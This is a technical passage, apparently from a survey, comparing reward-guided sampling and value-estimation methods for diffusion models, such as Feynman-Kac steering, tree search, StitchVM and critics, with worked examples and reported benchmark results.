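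The weight in particle methods contains two estimated values, and the second makes the errors cancel. Li and colleagues consider having two estimates a drawback because the errors could compound. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, leave the second estimate out of the weight they print for particle methods. Resampling with that weight at every step would count the estimated value again each time and tilt the samples far too strongly.

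### Feynman-Kac steering

The weights above are one choice among many. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) allow any sequence of weights whose product along a run is exp(r(x_0)/β). They call these weights potentials and the method Feynman-Kac steering, after a formula for averages over weighted random processes. Sampling converges to the same target with any such choice, but some choices need many more particles than others.

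They compare three potentials:

- **Difference:** the weight described above, which rewards an increase in estimated value.
- **Max:** a weight based on the highest value the particle has had so far.
- **Sum:** a weight based on all its past values added together.

For the last two, the weight at the final step divides out all the earlier ones, so that the product is still right.

In the same framework, the sampler can draw x_(t−1) from a distribution q other than the base step p, such as a guided one. It then multiplies the weight by p(x_(t−1) | x_t)/q(x_(t−1) | x_t). A sampler can therefore use DPS to propose good states and use the weights to correct for errors in the DPS gradient.

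In the main image experiment, Singhal and colleagues used four particles, the ImageReward preference model and β = 0.1. They estimated values with the denoised mean and resampled at five of the 100 steps. The table shows GenEval scores for the particle with the highest reward.

| Model | One sample | Best of 4 | Feynman-Kac, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
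| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Steering scores highest in every row, but choosing the best of four unguided images gives between 77% and 97% of the improvement. Steering compares more favourably with gradient guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, gradient guidance with the same reward took 20 seconds per image and scored 0.45, while four particles without gradients took 8 seconds and scored 0.54. Using both took 55 seconds and scored 0.56.

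### Why do few particles collapse?

A method that converges with unlimited particles can still be inaccurate with four. At β = 0.1, a particle whose estimated value has risen by 0.5 more than the others' gets a weight 148 times as large. If the other three are equal, it receives about 98% of the copies. If its estimate was wrong, later weights can't correct the mistake, because the better particles no longer exist.

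Resampling also removes particles by chance. Even if four particles have equal weights, each has a 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 probability of being dropped when four are drawn with replacement. Resampling at only a few steps limits this loss.

Value estimates are least accurate at high noise, when copies of a particle can still develop into different images. By the time the estimates are good, late in sampling, copies made then end up nearly identical. In a test by Li and colleagues with 60 particles and the prompt "cat", most of the final images looked alike. SVDD's images were more varied because each came from a separate run.

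Samplers also need fresh noise between resampling steps. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025), which adapts the method to flow matching, allows both stochastic and deterministic steps. With deterministic steps, two copies of a particle follow the same path to the same output, so resampling can only choose among the starting noises.

Collapse also complicates the comparison of potentials. With four particles on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average GenEval score was 0.616 for the max potential, 0.578 for the difference potential and 0.569 for the sum. Singhal and colleagues explain that the difference potential gives no extra weight to a particle that reached the maximum reward early and stayed there. They also found that the max potential can produce less varied images. The max potential favours high values repeatedly, and the last weight can hardly correct the excess with only four particles. Its higher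 score may therefore come from tilting the samples more strongly than β specifies.

Better value estimates help when there are few particles. Singhal and colleagues steered an unconditional ImageNet model toward a target class, using four particles and guided proposals. With the denoised-mean estimate, the average probability of the target class was 0.59 for the difference potential and 0.65 for the max potential. With a classifier trained on noisy images, it was 0.88 for both. The classifier also supplied the gradient for the proposals, so the improvement did not come from the particle weights alone.

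Their test on text better isolates the effect of the weights. The reward was a toxicity classifier's score, as in red-teaming, where developers look for rare harmful outputs. The base model, a discrete diffusion model called MDLM, generated toxic text 0.3% of the time.

| Value estimate | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sampled completions per particle | 23.0% | 53.4% |
| 16 sampled completions per particle | 37.0% | 64.7% |

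Both changes helped, but doubling the number of particles helped more than quadrupling the number of completions.

### Learning from finished runs with a tree

Particle samplers and SVDD forget everything when a run ends. If a noisy state that looked poor leads to an excellent image, the next run will underestimate it again. Diffusion Tree Sampling keeps this information. It stores noisy states in a tree in which the children of x_t are possible next states, and each node keeps a value estimate and a visit count. Jain and colleagues build the tree by repeating four steps:

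1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down, choosing each child with probability proportional to exp(V̂/β).
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a node that may have more children, draw a new one from the base model's step. The number of children a node may have grows with its visits.
3. **Rollout.** Run the base model from the new child to a finished output, and add the whole path to the tree.
4. **Backup.** Score the output, then update every node on the path with the soft Bellman equation. The new value of a node is β log of the average of exp(V̂/β) over its children.

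Suppose a node has three children with value 0, and a new fourth child leads to a reward of 4. At β = 1, the node's value rises from 0 to log((3 + 54.6)/4) = 2.67. The values of the nodes above it also rise, so later runs are more likely to return to this branch. Selection does not need to include the base probabilities, because the base model already generated the children in the right proportions.

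The estimates use only the rewards of finished outputs, so they avoid the first Jensen gap. They also use the exponential average, so the second gap disappears as the tree grows. Jain and colleagues prove that the samples converge to the tilted distribution as the number of runs goes to infinity, if the reward is bounded. A finite tree still underestimates soft values for the same reason that a few completions do.

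They also measured how closely samples match a target distribution, which was not possible in the SVDD experiments. In one test, they steered an unconditional CIFAR-10 model toward each of ten classes, using up to a million network calls. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The third column is the average log-probability that the classifier used as the reward gave to the target class.

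| Method | FID | Log-probability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.486 | −0.002 | 0.551 |
| Particle resampling | 0.313 | −0.102 | 0.487 |
| DAS (particles with gradients and a gradual tilt) | 0.241 | −0.584 | 0.530 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.195 | −0.305 | 0.542 |

DPS would look like the best method by reward alone, because its reward is almost perfect, but it has the worst FID. Particle resampling also gets a higher reward than the tree, but its images are less varied. The tree's lead over DAS is modest. Real images of a class also only approximate the target, since the classifier is about 85% accurate.

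For users who want one good image, Jain and colleagues propose a version of tree search that picks the child with the highest sum of value and a bonus for rarely visited children. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the aesthetic predictor, particle resampling reached higher scores at every level of compute, but optimizing for the score visibly distorted its images. The tree search scored lower, and its images stayed faithful to the prompts. The example images took 100,000 network calls per prompt, enough to generate 2,000 ordinary images at 50 steps each.

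Jain and colleagues suggest that soft values protect against reward hacking, because a high reward that the base model almost never reaches adds little to the average. But an output with probability p contributes p exp(r/β), so when the temperature β is low, a very unlikely output can still dominate the average, as +1 does in our one-pixel example. Their text experiments also cast some doubt on the explanation. The search worked best when it backed up the maximum instead of the soft average, and its outputs were still more varied than those of particle resampling. Using real rewards instead of denoised-mean estimates may matter more than using the soft average.

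The tree method is also harder to parallelise because each run depends on the previous ones. Sampling from a finished tree needs no network calls, but drawing many more samples than the tree has outputs will produce repeats.

### Rejection sampling with a learned threshold

SVDD always keeps one of its M candidates, even if all of them are poor, whereas rejection sampling keeps drawing until it accepts one. If V̂ never exceeds B, accepting each candidate with probability exp((V̂ − B)/β) samples exactly from the distribution that V̂ defines for that step. This removes the error from finite M, but it can take a very large number of candidates.

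*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed bound with a threshold that depends on the current state. The threshold is lower in states that are unlikely to lead to high rewards, so the sampler doesn't keep rejecting candidates there indefinitely. It accepts every candidate above the threshold with probability 1. This causes the remaining error, because exact sampling would favor the candidates with the highest values among them.

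With exact values in the L and R example, the threshold has the following effect:

| Threshold | Average candidates per step | Probability of moving to R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the highest possible reward) | 8.6 | 0.87 |
| 3.33 (the value of R) | 4.4 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.65 |

Lowering the threshold to the value of R halves the work without introducing error, but lowering it further does introduce error. Madhow and colleagues train the threshold so that the next state's value exceeds it with probability at most δ, which the user chooses. The training uses the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of extreme values, which gives the method its name.

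Their guarantees cover the two errors separately, and both use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. One theorem bounds the distance between their sampler and exact rejection sampling with the same V̂. The bound is proportional to δ and grows when the next state's value is hard to predict from the current one.

The other theorem limits the error caused by V̂ itself. If the reward lies between −b and b, the distance between sampling with V̂ and sampling with the true soft value is at most

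(e^(2b/β)/2) √(Σ_t E[(V̂_t − V_t)²]/β²)

The first factor makes this bound weak. With b = 2, the factor is 27 at β = 1 and about 10^17 at β = 0.1, the temperature in the Feynman-Kac image experiments. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative in that setting unless V̂ is almost perfect.

Madhow and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians and on LLaDA, a language diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. On the mixture, the method closely matched exact rejection sampling but used 5.5 times the compute of an unguided sample, while rejection sampling used 69 times. Both methods missed the true target because V̂ was wrong, which is consistent with the theory.

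On LLaDA, the task was to write three sentences that start with A, B and C. At β = 0.1, the learned threshold raised the average reward from 0.77 to 0.92 with 1.6 times the usual compute. Exact rejection sampling needed 12.6 times the usual compute to reach the same reward. The best of two samples scored 0.89. The method can increase compute in smaller steps than SVDD or best-of-N, which at least double it.

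### Building the noise instead of searching for it

All the candidates in SVDD share the same mean and differ only in their random noise, so choosing a candidate amounts to choosing a noise vector. *NoiseTilt* constructs a favourable noise vector directly. It does need a gradient, that of the denoised-mean estimate, so it is unsuitable for a docking program. But it uses the gradient differently from DPS:

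x_(t−1) = mean of the base step + σ_t (√ρ w + √(1 − ρ) z)

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise, w is a modified version of the gradient, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. Raw gradients contain a lot of visible structure, which can cause artefacts when it appears in an image model's noise. To avoid this, a whitening procedure sorts the gradient's entries, clips them to the ranges expected of Gaussian noise, and repeats this in several transformed versions of the vector. The result, w, looks statistically like noise but still points partly along the gradient.

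Once x_t is known, w is fixed, so the average next state moves by σ_t √ρ w. The paper describes this as leaving the base mean unchanged, which is true only of the first term in the formula. The method differs from DPS in that the shift resembles ordinary noise.

The shift can also be much larger than anything a search would find. In 10,000 dimensions, w has length about 100, so ρ = 0.01 moves the state 10 standard deviations along w. The best of 20 random draws moves 1.9 standard deviations along a given direction on average. This probably explains much of the method's efficiency. On FLUX with the aesthetic predictor, the results were:

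| Method | Network calls | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 25 | 6.03 |
| Best-of-N | 500 | 6.73 |
| DPS with best-of-N | 500 | 6.76 |
| SVDD | 500 | 7.14 |
| NoiseTilt | 25 | 7.45 |
| NoiseTilt with best-of-N | 500 | 7.97 |

SVDD's lead over best-of-N is larger here than in the original experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The number of calls somewhat understates the compute that NoiseTilt and DPS use, because it leaves out their backward passes.

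When the target was PickScore, NoiseTilt with 25 calls again scored higher than SVDD with 500 (0.222 against 0.220). But its images scored lower on ImageReward, which neither method was optimising (0.53 against 0.76).

Even with an exact value function, NoiseTilt would not sample from the tilted distribution. The exact correction is σ_t² ∇V_t/β, which is small where the remaining choices hardly affect the reward. Whitening gives w about the same length whether the gradient is strong or weak, so the size of NoiseTilt's correction depends on ρ and not on how much the reward can still increase.

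## What do learned value models and critics estimate?

Scoring denoised means and generating completions both take extra computation at every sampling step. A value model moves most of that computation to training. It is a network that takes a noisy state and its noise level, predicts a value in one call, and can supply a gradient for guidance. In reinforcement learning, such a network is called a critic. Its predictions depend on how it was trained, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

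### Training targets

SVDD-MC uses the simplest method. It fits a network f(x_t) to the rewards of finished outputs with a squared-error loss, so the network estimates the expected reward.

Uehara and colleagues show that if the target is exp(r/β) instead, the best f is exp(V_t/β), so β log f gives the soft value. They allow the training states to come from any distribution. The choice of distribution doesn't change the best f at the states it covers, but it affects where a network with limited capacity makes its errors.

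These targets become extremely large when β is small. In the one-pixel model, the rewards 0 and 4 become targets of 1 and 54.6 at β = 1, and of 1 and 8.9 million at β = 0.25. Suppose that at β = 0.25 the network overshoots by 1% of the largest target at a state that can lead only to −1. This counts as a small error in the loss, but it raises the predicted soft value from 0 to 2.85. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward first keeps all the targets at or below 1, but it doesn't change their ratios, so the error in the soft value stays the same.

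The soft Bellman equation provides a target that requires only the next denoising step. Starting from the clean end, we fit f(x_t) to exp(V̂_(t−1)(x_(t−1))/β) and again take β log f. With exact fits, this gives the soft value at every noise level. The targets are less noisy than those from finished outputs because V̂_(t−1) already averages over the remaining steps. If we drop the exponential and fit f to V̂_(t−1) itself, we again get the expected reward instead of the soft value.

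However, errors carry over from each level to the next. If V̂_(t−1) is wrong by at most 0.02 everywhere, the value it implies at level t is also wrong by at most 0.02, and fitting the network at that level adds a new error. If each fit adds an error of up to 0.02, the total can reach 1 over 50 levels.

Exponential averages also give more weight to overestimates than to underestimates. If the errors at the possible next states are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, the errors raise the implied value by s²/(2β). For s = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this is 0.05 per level, or 2.5 over 50 levels. The real increase is probably smaller, because a smooth network makes similar errors at neighbouring states.

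### What an RL critic measures

Reinforcement learning treats the diffusion model as a policy that chooses each denoising step. A critic predicts the return, the total reward the current policy will collect from x_t onward. Training makes a step more likely if the run did better than the critic predicted. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, also limits how far each update can change the policy.

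*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (2024) trains such a critic with one-step Bellman targets. Its value function is the expected sum of future costs under the current diffusion model, so the correct values change whenever the model changes.

To compare critics with the soft value, we need to know whether the return includes the KL penalty. Suppose it does, and let π be the current policy:

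J^π(x_t) = E_π[r(x_0) − β Σ log(π(x_(s−1) | x_s)/p(x_(s−1) | x_s)) | x_t]

The sum covers all the remaining steps. For the optimal steps p*, we know from the telescoping product that β Σ log(p*/p) = r(x_0) − V_t(x_t) along every path. Using this to replace r(x_0) gives

J^π(x_t) = V_t(x_t) − β KL(π || p*)

where the divergence is between the remaining paths from x_t. So the KL-regularised return is never above the soft value, and equals it only if the policy is optimal from x_t onward. If the policy is still the base model, the return is the expected reward, and the missing amount is the second Jensen gap.

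*NoiseTilt* defines its value function as the maximum of this return. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) uses the continuous-time version from stochastic control.

A critic trained on the reward alone learns E_π[r(x_0) | x_t], which leaves out the penalty. The table shows both quantities for our one-pixel state at β = 1, where the soft value is 1.85. We assume that training changes only the chance of reaching +1.

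| Policy's chance of reaching +1 | Reward-only critic | KL-regularised critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (base model) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.49 |
| 0.86 (optimal policy) | 3.43 | 1.85 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.70 |

The reward-only critic's estimate passes through 1.85 during training, but only by coincidence. At the optimal policy, it is too high by β times the policy's KL divergence from the base model, an error of 1.58 here.

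### Errors from the network and its training data

A value model with the right target can still be wrong. The network may be too small or too smooth to represent the value. Its training rewards also vary, because each noisy state can lead to several outcomes, though more data reduces the resulting error. At our one-pixel state, the reward has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so it takes about 144 examples to estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.1.

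More data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong distribution. Suppose the value model learns from a dataset with distribution d(x_0), while the generator produces images from p(x_0). With enough data, the model learns the expected reward under d. The noising formula is the same for both distributions, so the covariance identity from earlier applies to each, and subtracting one from the other gives Kim's formula for the error in the gradient:

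∇E_d[r | x_t] − ∇E_p[r | x_t] = (a_t/s_t²) (Cov_d(x_0, r | x_t) − Cov_p(x_0, r | x_t))

For example, suppose +1 makes up 20% of the dataset but 50% of the generator's outputs. At t = 0.5, the learned gradient of the expected reward is 0.42 at x_t = −0.55 and 3.40 at x_t = +0.55, while the correct gradient is 1.44 at both points. The guidance is therefore too weak for a sample heading to −1 and too strong for one already heading to +1.

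At low noise, x_t almost determines x_0, so the two posteriors agree. At high noise they approach the two original distributions. Kim makes this precise by splitting the KL divergence between the distributions. Adding the same noise to both gives pairs (x_0, x_t) whose total divergence is still KL(p || d). Part of this is the divergence between the noisy states, and the rest is the average divergence between the posteriors:

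Δ_t = KL(p || d) − KL(p_t || d_t)

This remainder is 0 for clean data and never falls as the noise increases. If the reward lies between −B and B, the average error in the expected reward is at most B √(2Δ_t). In the example, the bound at pure noise is 1.34 and the actual error is 1.2.

The bound is probably useless for text-to-image models, because it becomes trivial once Δ_t reaches 2, and a prompt that narrows the images to one in a thousand already gives a divergence of about 7 at pure noise. The bound also covers only the value, not its gradient.

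Kim tested the mismatch on the same two-dimensional mixture as DPS, using training data in which the rewarded cluster was rarer and slightly displaced. The learned gradient was least accurate at the highest noise, and guidance sent too few samples to the rewarded cluster. To fix this, Kim proposes evaluating the value model at a less noisy state, one sampler step ahead.

A network can also learn the gradient directly. Adjoint guidance flow, a method for robot policies that Kim analyses, predicts how a small change in x_t would change the reward at the end of a deterministic path. Like other methods that use a deterministic endpoint, it ignores the spread of possible outcomes. For standard Gaussian data and a linear reward with slope 1, the unguided target at t = 0.9 is 1.10, while the exact soft-value gradient is 0.12.

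### StitchVM

Training a value model from scratch for every reward would take a lot of data. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* avoids this by joining two pretrained networks into one, called StitchVM. The first few layers of the diffusion model, which already process noisy images, feed into the later layers of a reward model, which already score images. A small connecting layer translates between the two.

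Finding a good place to join them takes less than an hour of GPU time for CLIP at 512 × 512 resolution:

1. Take 200 images and add a random amount of noise to each.
2. Record the diffusion model's features for each noisy image, and the reward model's features for the clean original.
3. For each pair of layers, find the linear map that best predicts the clean features from the noisy ones. This is ordinary least squares, so it needs no iterative training.
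4. Join the networks at the pair with the smallest error.

The search considers only the first four layers of the reward model. Joining CLIP at a later layer raised the error about tenfold, and further training couldn't make up for this. Among the early layers, the error only roughly predicted the final quality. The chosen pair scored 48.3% on a test of matching images with captions, while the best pair scored 49.7%.

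The diffusion layers then stay frozen while the connecting layer and the rest of the reward model train on unlabelled images. For CLIP with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the whole procedure takes about 10 GPU-hours at 512 × 512 and 24.5 at 1024 × 1024.

### What does StitchVM's loss teach it?

The paper introduces the loss as the squared difference between StitchVM's output and the clean image's reward. Minimizing this loss would make StitchVM predict the expected reward, but in practice training mostly matches the reward model's internal features. The two objectives can give different results because the reward computed from average features generally differs from the average reward.

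For CLIP and the preference model HPSv2, one part of the loss compares image embeddings after scaling them to length 1. The prediction that minimizes this part is the average embedding, rescaled to length 1. Its similarity to the prompt is the expected reward divided by the average embedding's length before rescaling. If a noisy state could lead to two equally likely images with embeddings at right angles, that length would be 0.71, and StitchVM would overestimate the expected reward by 41%. Real embeddings are usually closer together, so the overestimate is probably smaller, but it should grow with noise.

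The version for the aesthetic predictor also compares scores directly, but its loss grows only linearly for large errors, which gives less weight to rare, high rewards. At our one-pixel state, the usual form of this loss would train the network to predict a value of 0.11 instead of 0.4.

StitchVM also works with reward models that contain a language model, such as HPSv3. Training matches the visual features that enter the language model, without running the language model itself. At high noise, the language model therefore receives something close to an average of many images' features, which is the first Jensen gap again, in feature space instead of pixel space.

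The training images come from two public datasets, and the diffusion layers receive an empty prompt. According to the paper, training on real images gives the same result as training on generated ones if the generator matches the distribution of real images exactly. But a generator with a prompt produces a much narrower range of images than these datasets contain. The model learns what makes "a red dog" more likely among pictures of all kinds, whereas a generator given that prompt already produces mostly red dogs, so early guidance may largely repeat the prompt's effect.

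### How well does StitchVM work?

The table shows how well it predicts the clean image's properties when joined to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The first test is matching images with captions, the second is predicting which of two images people prefer, and the third is rank correlation with human ratings.

| Noise level | CLIP: correct caption | HPSv2: correct preference | Aesthetic: correlation |
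|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model, clean images | 57.9% | 83.3% | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 57.2% | 82.0% | 0.614 |
| 0.5 | 54.4% | 81.4% | 0.601 |
| 0.75 | 34.1% | 79.0% | 0.545 |
| 0.9 | 3.6% | 75.4% | 0.396 |

Some of the decline at high noise is unavoidable, because a noisy state at t = 0.9 can lead to many different pictures, and even the exact expected reward could not identify the original's caption. The test therefore can't separate StitchVM's errors from the effect of information lost to noise. A version joined to the image encoder, without the diffusion layers, did much worse. With CLIP, it found the correct caption only 21% of the time at a noise level of 0.5.

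For gradient guidance, StitchVM replaces the long backward pass of DPS with a shorter one through the value model. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 1024 × 1024:

| Guidance reward | Method | Score on that reward | ImageReward | Seconds per image | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unguided | HPSv2 0.283, aesthetic 5.31 | 0.95 | | |
| HPSv2 | DPS | 0.335 | 0.96 | 52.8 | 56.4 |
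| HPSv2 | StitchVM | 0.348 | 1.22 | 16.5 | 26.0 |
| Aesthetic | DPS | 5.73 | 0.82 | 54.2 | 54.3 |
| Aesthetic | StitchVM | 5.87 | 0.98 | 14.7 | 23.4 |

The paper's headline speed-up of 3.7 times is for the aesthetic reward, and the speed-up for HPSv2 is 3.2 times. StitchVM also scored higher on ImageReward, which neither method was optimising, so its gains don't seem to come only from exploiting the target reward.

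In Feynman-Kac steering, a low-cost value model makes it practical to consider more candidates. During roughly the first 40% of sampling, each particle draws two possible next states and keeps the one with the higher predicted value. The usual resampling then follows. With four particles and HPSv2 as the reward, the GenEval scores were:

| Model | Unguided | Best of 4 | Feynman-Kac | Feynman-Kac with StitchVM |
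|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The method in the last column uses additional candidates as well as a different value estimate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the estimate's accuracy. Keeping the better candidate also changes the distribution of proposals, and the resampling weights don't correct for this. The method is therefore no longer guaranteed to converge to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows.

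On FLUX, eight particles with six candidates each matched 14 ordinary particles on the HPSv2 reward with 33% less compute. A StitchVM built from the Medium model could also steer the Large one, because both use the same latent space, and its GenEval score was slightly higher (0.72 against 0.70).

StitchVM can also shorten fine-tuning. DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method, normally generates complete images and scores them. With StitchVM, it stops generating each image partway and uses the predicted value instead. This reduced training from 191.5 to 84.7 GPU-hours, with almost the same final scores. The 84.7 hours appear to exclude the one-off training of the value models.

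DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through the last denoising steps, improved more. The GenEval score of its one-step version rose from 0.53 to 0.69, and it used 26% fewer GPU-hours. With DiffusionNFT, stopping in the first half of sampling gave consistently worse results than stopping in the middle, which fits the idea that value estimates are less informative at high noise.

StitchVM needs a reward model that is a neural network. To use it with a docking program, one would first have to train a network to imitate the program.

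### Does the expected reward rank states correctly?

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* argues that the expected reward is the leading term of the soft value when r/β is small. It concludes in its appendix that the two give nearly the same guidance and rank particles almost identically.

We can test the claim about rankings with the earlier comparison between our one-pixel state and a state that always leads to a reward of 1. Our state has an expected reward of 0.4, so the expected reward ranks it below the other state at every temperature. This ranking is wrong whenever β is below about 2, because our state's soft value is then above 1. At β = 0.25, our state should get a resampling weight about 16,000 times as large as the other's, but using the expected reward gives it one-eleventh of the other's weight.

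This example has a rare outcome with a large reward. For a more typical case, suppose the rewards reachable from a state are Gaussian with variance τ². The exact tilt raises their average by τ²/β, and the second Jensen gap is τ²/(2β), so the approximation omits a term half as large as the improvement the tilt is meant to produce. The omitted term cancels if all the states being compared have the same variance. Otherwise, the approximation is safe only when the intended improvement is small.

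The missing term was not especially small in the experiments. StitchVM guidance raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.283 to 0.348. If that increase had come from an exact tilt of Gaussian rewards, the missing term at the start of sampling would have been about 0.03. According to the appendix, the expected reward kept most of the ranking information in practice, but the published comparisons don't include a value model trained on the soft value.

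### A diffusion model as its own critic

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) trains a critic with PPO during fine-tuning. The critic starts as a copy of the diffusion model and works directly on noisy latents, whereas earlier critics for diffusion models decoded a rough image from each noisy state and scored that. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, small attention modules collect information at three layers, and a final network turns it into one number.

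The original diffusion model outputs an image-sized prediction, so the new critic's values are initially poor. Liang and colleagues therefore train the critic alone for a few iterations before updating the policy. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 15 iterations of this warm-up raised the final GenEval score from 0.54 to 0.64, but 100 iterations gave only 0.59. Feeding the noise level directly into the last part of the critic also helped.

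They compared the method with GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares several images made from the same prompt. Both methods generated the same number of images in training.

| Model and reward | Before training | GRPO | Latent critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.173 | 0.378 | 0.391 |
| SD 1.5, GenEval | 0.156 | 0.589 | 0.639 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
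| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.201 | 0.962 | 0.976 |

The initial scores are low because classifier-free guidance was off. Each model was trained on the reward in its row, so the table measures how well the methods optimise that reward. The images may have got worse in other ways. Models trained only on GenEval often produced the right objects with little or no background. When Liang and colleagues trained the Medium model on three rewards at once, the critic method scored higher than GRPO on GenEval (0.924 against 0.771) but lower on HPSv2.1 (0.313 against 0.339).

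The critic that works on latents also outperformed those that work on images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the HPSv2.1 reward, policies trained with image-based critics scored between 0.332 and 0.361, while the policy trained with the latent critic scored 0.391. Computing values took 28–35 seconds with the image-based critics and 10 seconds with the latent one.

This critic learns the expected reward of the current policy, without a KL penalty, so it does not estimate the base model's soft value. Its training states come from that policy, which avoids a mismatch between the dataset and the generator. After training, Liang and colleagues use the critic's gradient to steer the fine-tuned model further. To leading order in r/β, this tilts the fine-tuned model's distribution instead of the base model's. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one guided image scored higher than the best of several unguided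 images from the fine-tuned model. On the Medium model, one guided image scored lower than the best of several unguided images but higher than a single one.

Adding a KL penalty slowed training, but at similar reward levels the images showed similar signs of reward hacking. The penalty would make the return a lower bound on the soft value, but it would not correct a flawed reward.

### Critics that target the soft value

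Gao, Zha and Zhou (2025), in *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning*, include the KL penalty in the return and learn the optimal value, not the value of the current policy. They prove that the best action at each moment is drawn from a Gaussian centred on the score plus half the gradient of the optimal value. In our notation this gradient term is ∇V_t/β, the exact correction. They also add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, which changes the value by an amount that depends only on time and so does not affect the gradient.

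To see how a critic can learn the optimal value while the policy is still poor, rearrange the formula for the optimal step:

V_t(x_t) = V_(t−1)(x_(t−1)) − β log(p*(x_(t−1) | x_t)/p(x_(t−1) | x_t))

This holds for every possible next state, regardless of how the sampler reached it. In the earlier example at β = 1, the value at L is 0 and the log-ratio is −1.85, while the value at R is 3.33 and the log-ratio is 1.48. Subtracting the log-ratio from the value gives V_t = 1.85 in both cases. Gao and colleagues use a continuous-time condition with the same property, and they adjust the policy and critic together until the condition holds along the sampled paths.

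Their method trains a diffusion model from scratch, so the KL penalty is relative to the data distribution instead of a base model. This requires the data's score, which they estimate from a weighted average of training examples. They report that one randomly chosen example per step is enough for image generation. But with one example the weights normally cancel, so the estimate ignores how well that example fits the noisy state. This biases the critic's training signal, and the critic may not converge to the exact soft value. Their formulation also allows a pretrained score, which would avoid this problem.

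In tests on two-dimensional data, the method did about as well as DPOK, a KL-penalised fine-tuning method, when DPOK started from a good pretrained model, and much better than DPOK when the pretrained model was poor.

*Value-as-Return* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses the optimal value to fine-tune an existing model. It first trains a lightweight network to predict a distribution of values from a noisy image. The generator then produces alternative versions of a short stretch of denoising, and the network's predictions determine which ones to reinforce.

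With the exact soft value, a short stretch of steps is enough, without finishing the image and tracing the reward back, because the formula for the optimal step also holds over several steps. Predicting the distribution of rewards could also avoid the exploding targets of exponential regression. In the one-pixel example, a network that learned "reward 4 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0" would give the soft value at every temperature.

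Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough model capacity, their procedure is equivalent to training a diffusion model on the reward-tilted distribution. They also report higher preference scores and shorter training time than the competing methods they tested.

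## How do fine-tuning methods without a critic estimate the same gradient?

Many fine-tuning methods train no value model but still need a way to set how the network's prediction should change at each noisy state. For the change to match the noised target exactly, the aligned model's score at x_t should equal the base model's score plus ∇V_t(x_t)/β. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many published losses fit this sum by regression. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of ∇V_t.

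### The common loss

Write s_base for the base model's score, s_θ for the score of the model in training, and s_old for the score of the earlier copy that generated the current batch of images. The common loss is

E[ C_1 ( ‖s_θ − (s_base + w_t g_t)‖² + C_2 ‖s_θ − s_old‖² ) ]

where g_t is an estimate of ∇V_t/β.

The first squared term pulls the new score toward the estimated target. The estimate g_t is usually random because it depends on sampled images. Squared-error regression fits the average of its targets, so the average of g_t determines the score that training converges to, and the variance of g_t determines how many images training needs. The weight w_t strengthens or weakens the guidance at each noise level, and any value other than 1 changes the target. C_1 only sets how much each noise level counts in the loss.

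The second squared term keeps the new model close to the old one, because images from the old model provide little information about a very different model. It slows training without changing the model it converges to. In PPO and GRPO, C_2 is proportional to the reward. These methods usually subtract the average reward first, so C_2 is negative for an image with below-average reward, and the term pushes the new model away from the old one. They also clip large updates.

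The table sorts the methods by how they estimate ∇V_t.

| Source of the estimate | Methods |
|---|---|
| Reward gradient at the denoised mean of x_t | VGG-Flow, ReFL |
| Reward gradient at the denoised mean of x_(t−1) | SQDF, Residual ∇-DB |
| Reward gradient at the finished image, carried back through the sampler | DRaFT, Adjoint Matching |
| Reward of the finished image times the noise added at this step | REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO |

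VGG-Flow computes the same gradient as DPS. ReFL leaves out the denoiser's Jacobian, as FlowChef does. DRaFT backpropagates through every remaining denoising step. This needs so much memory that users normally backpropagate through only the last few steps and give the earlier ones no guidance.

Adjoint Matching also starts from the reward gradient at the finished image. It carries this gradient backward through the steps, adding the gradient of the KL penalty at each one. Because it includes this penalty, the average result is exactly ∇V_t if the model is already optimal.

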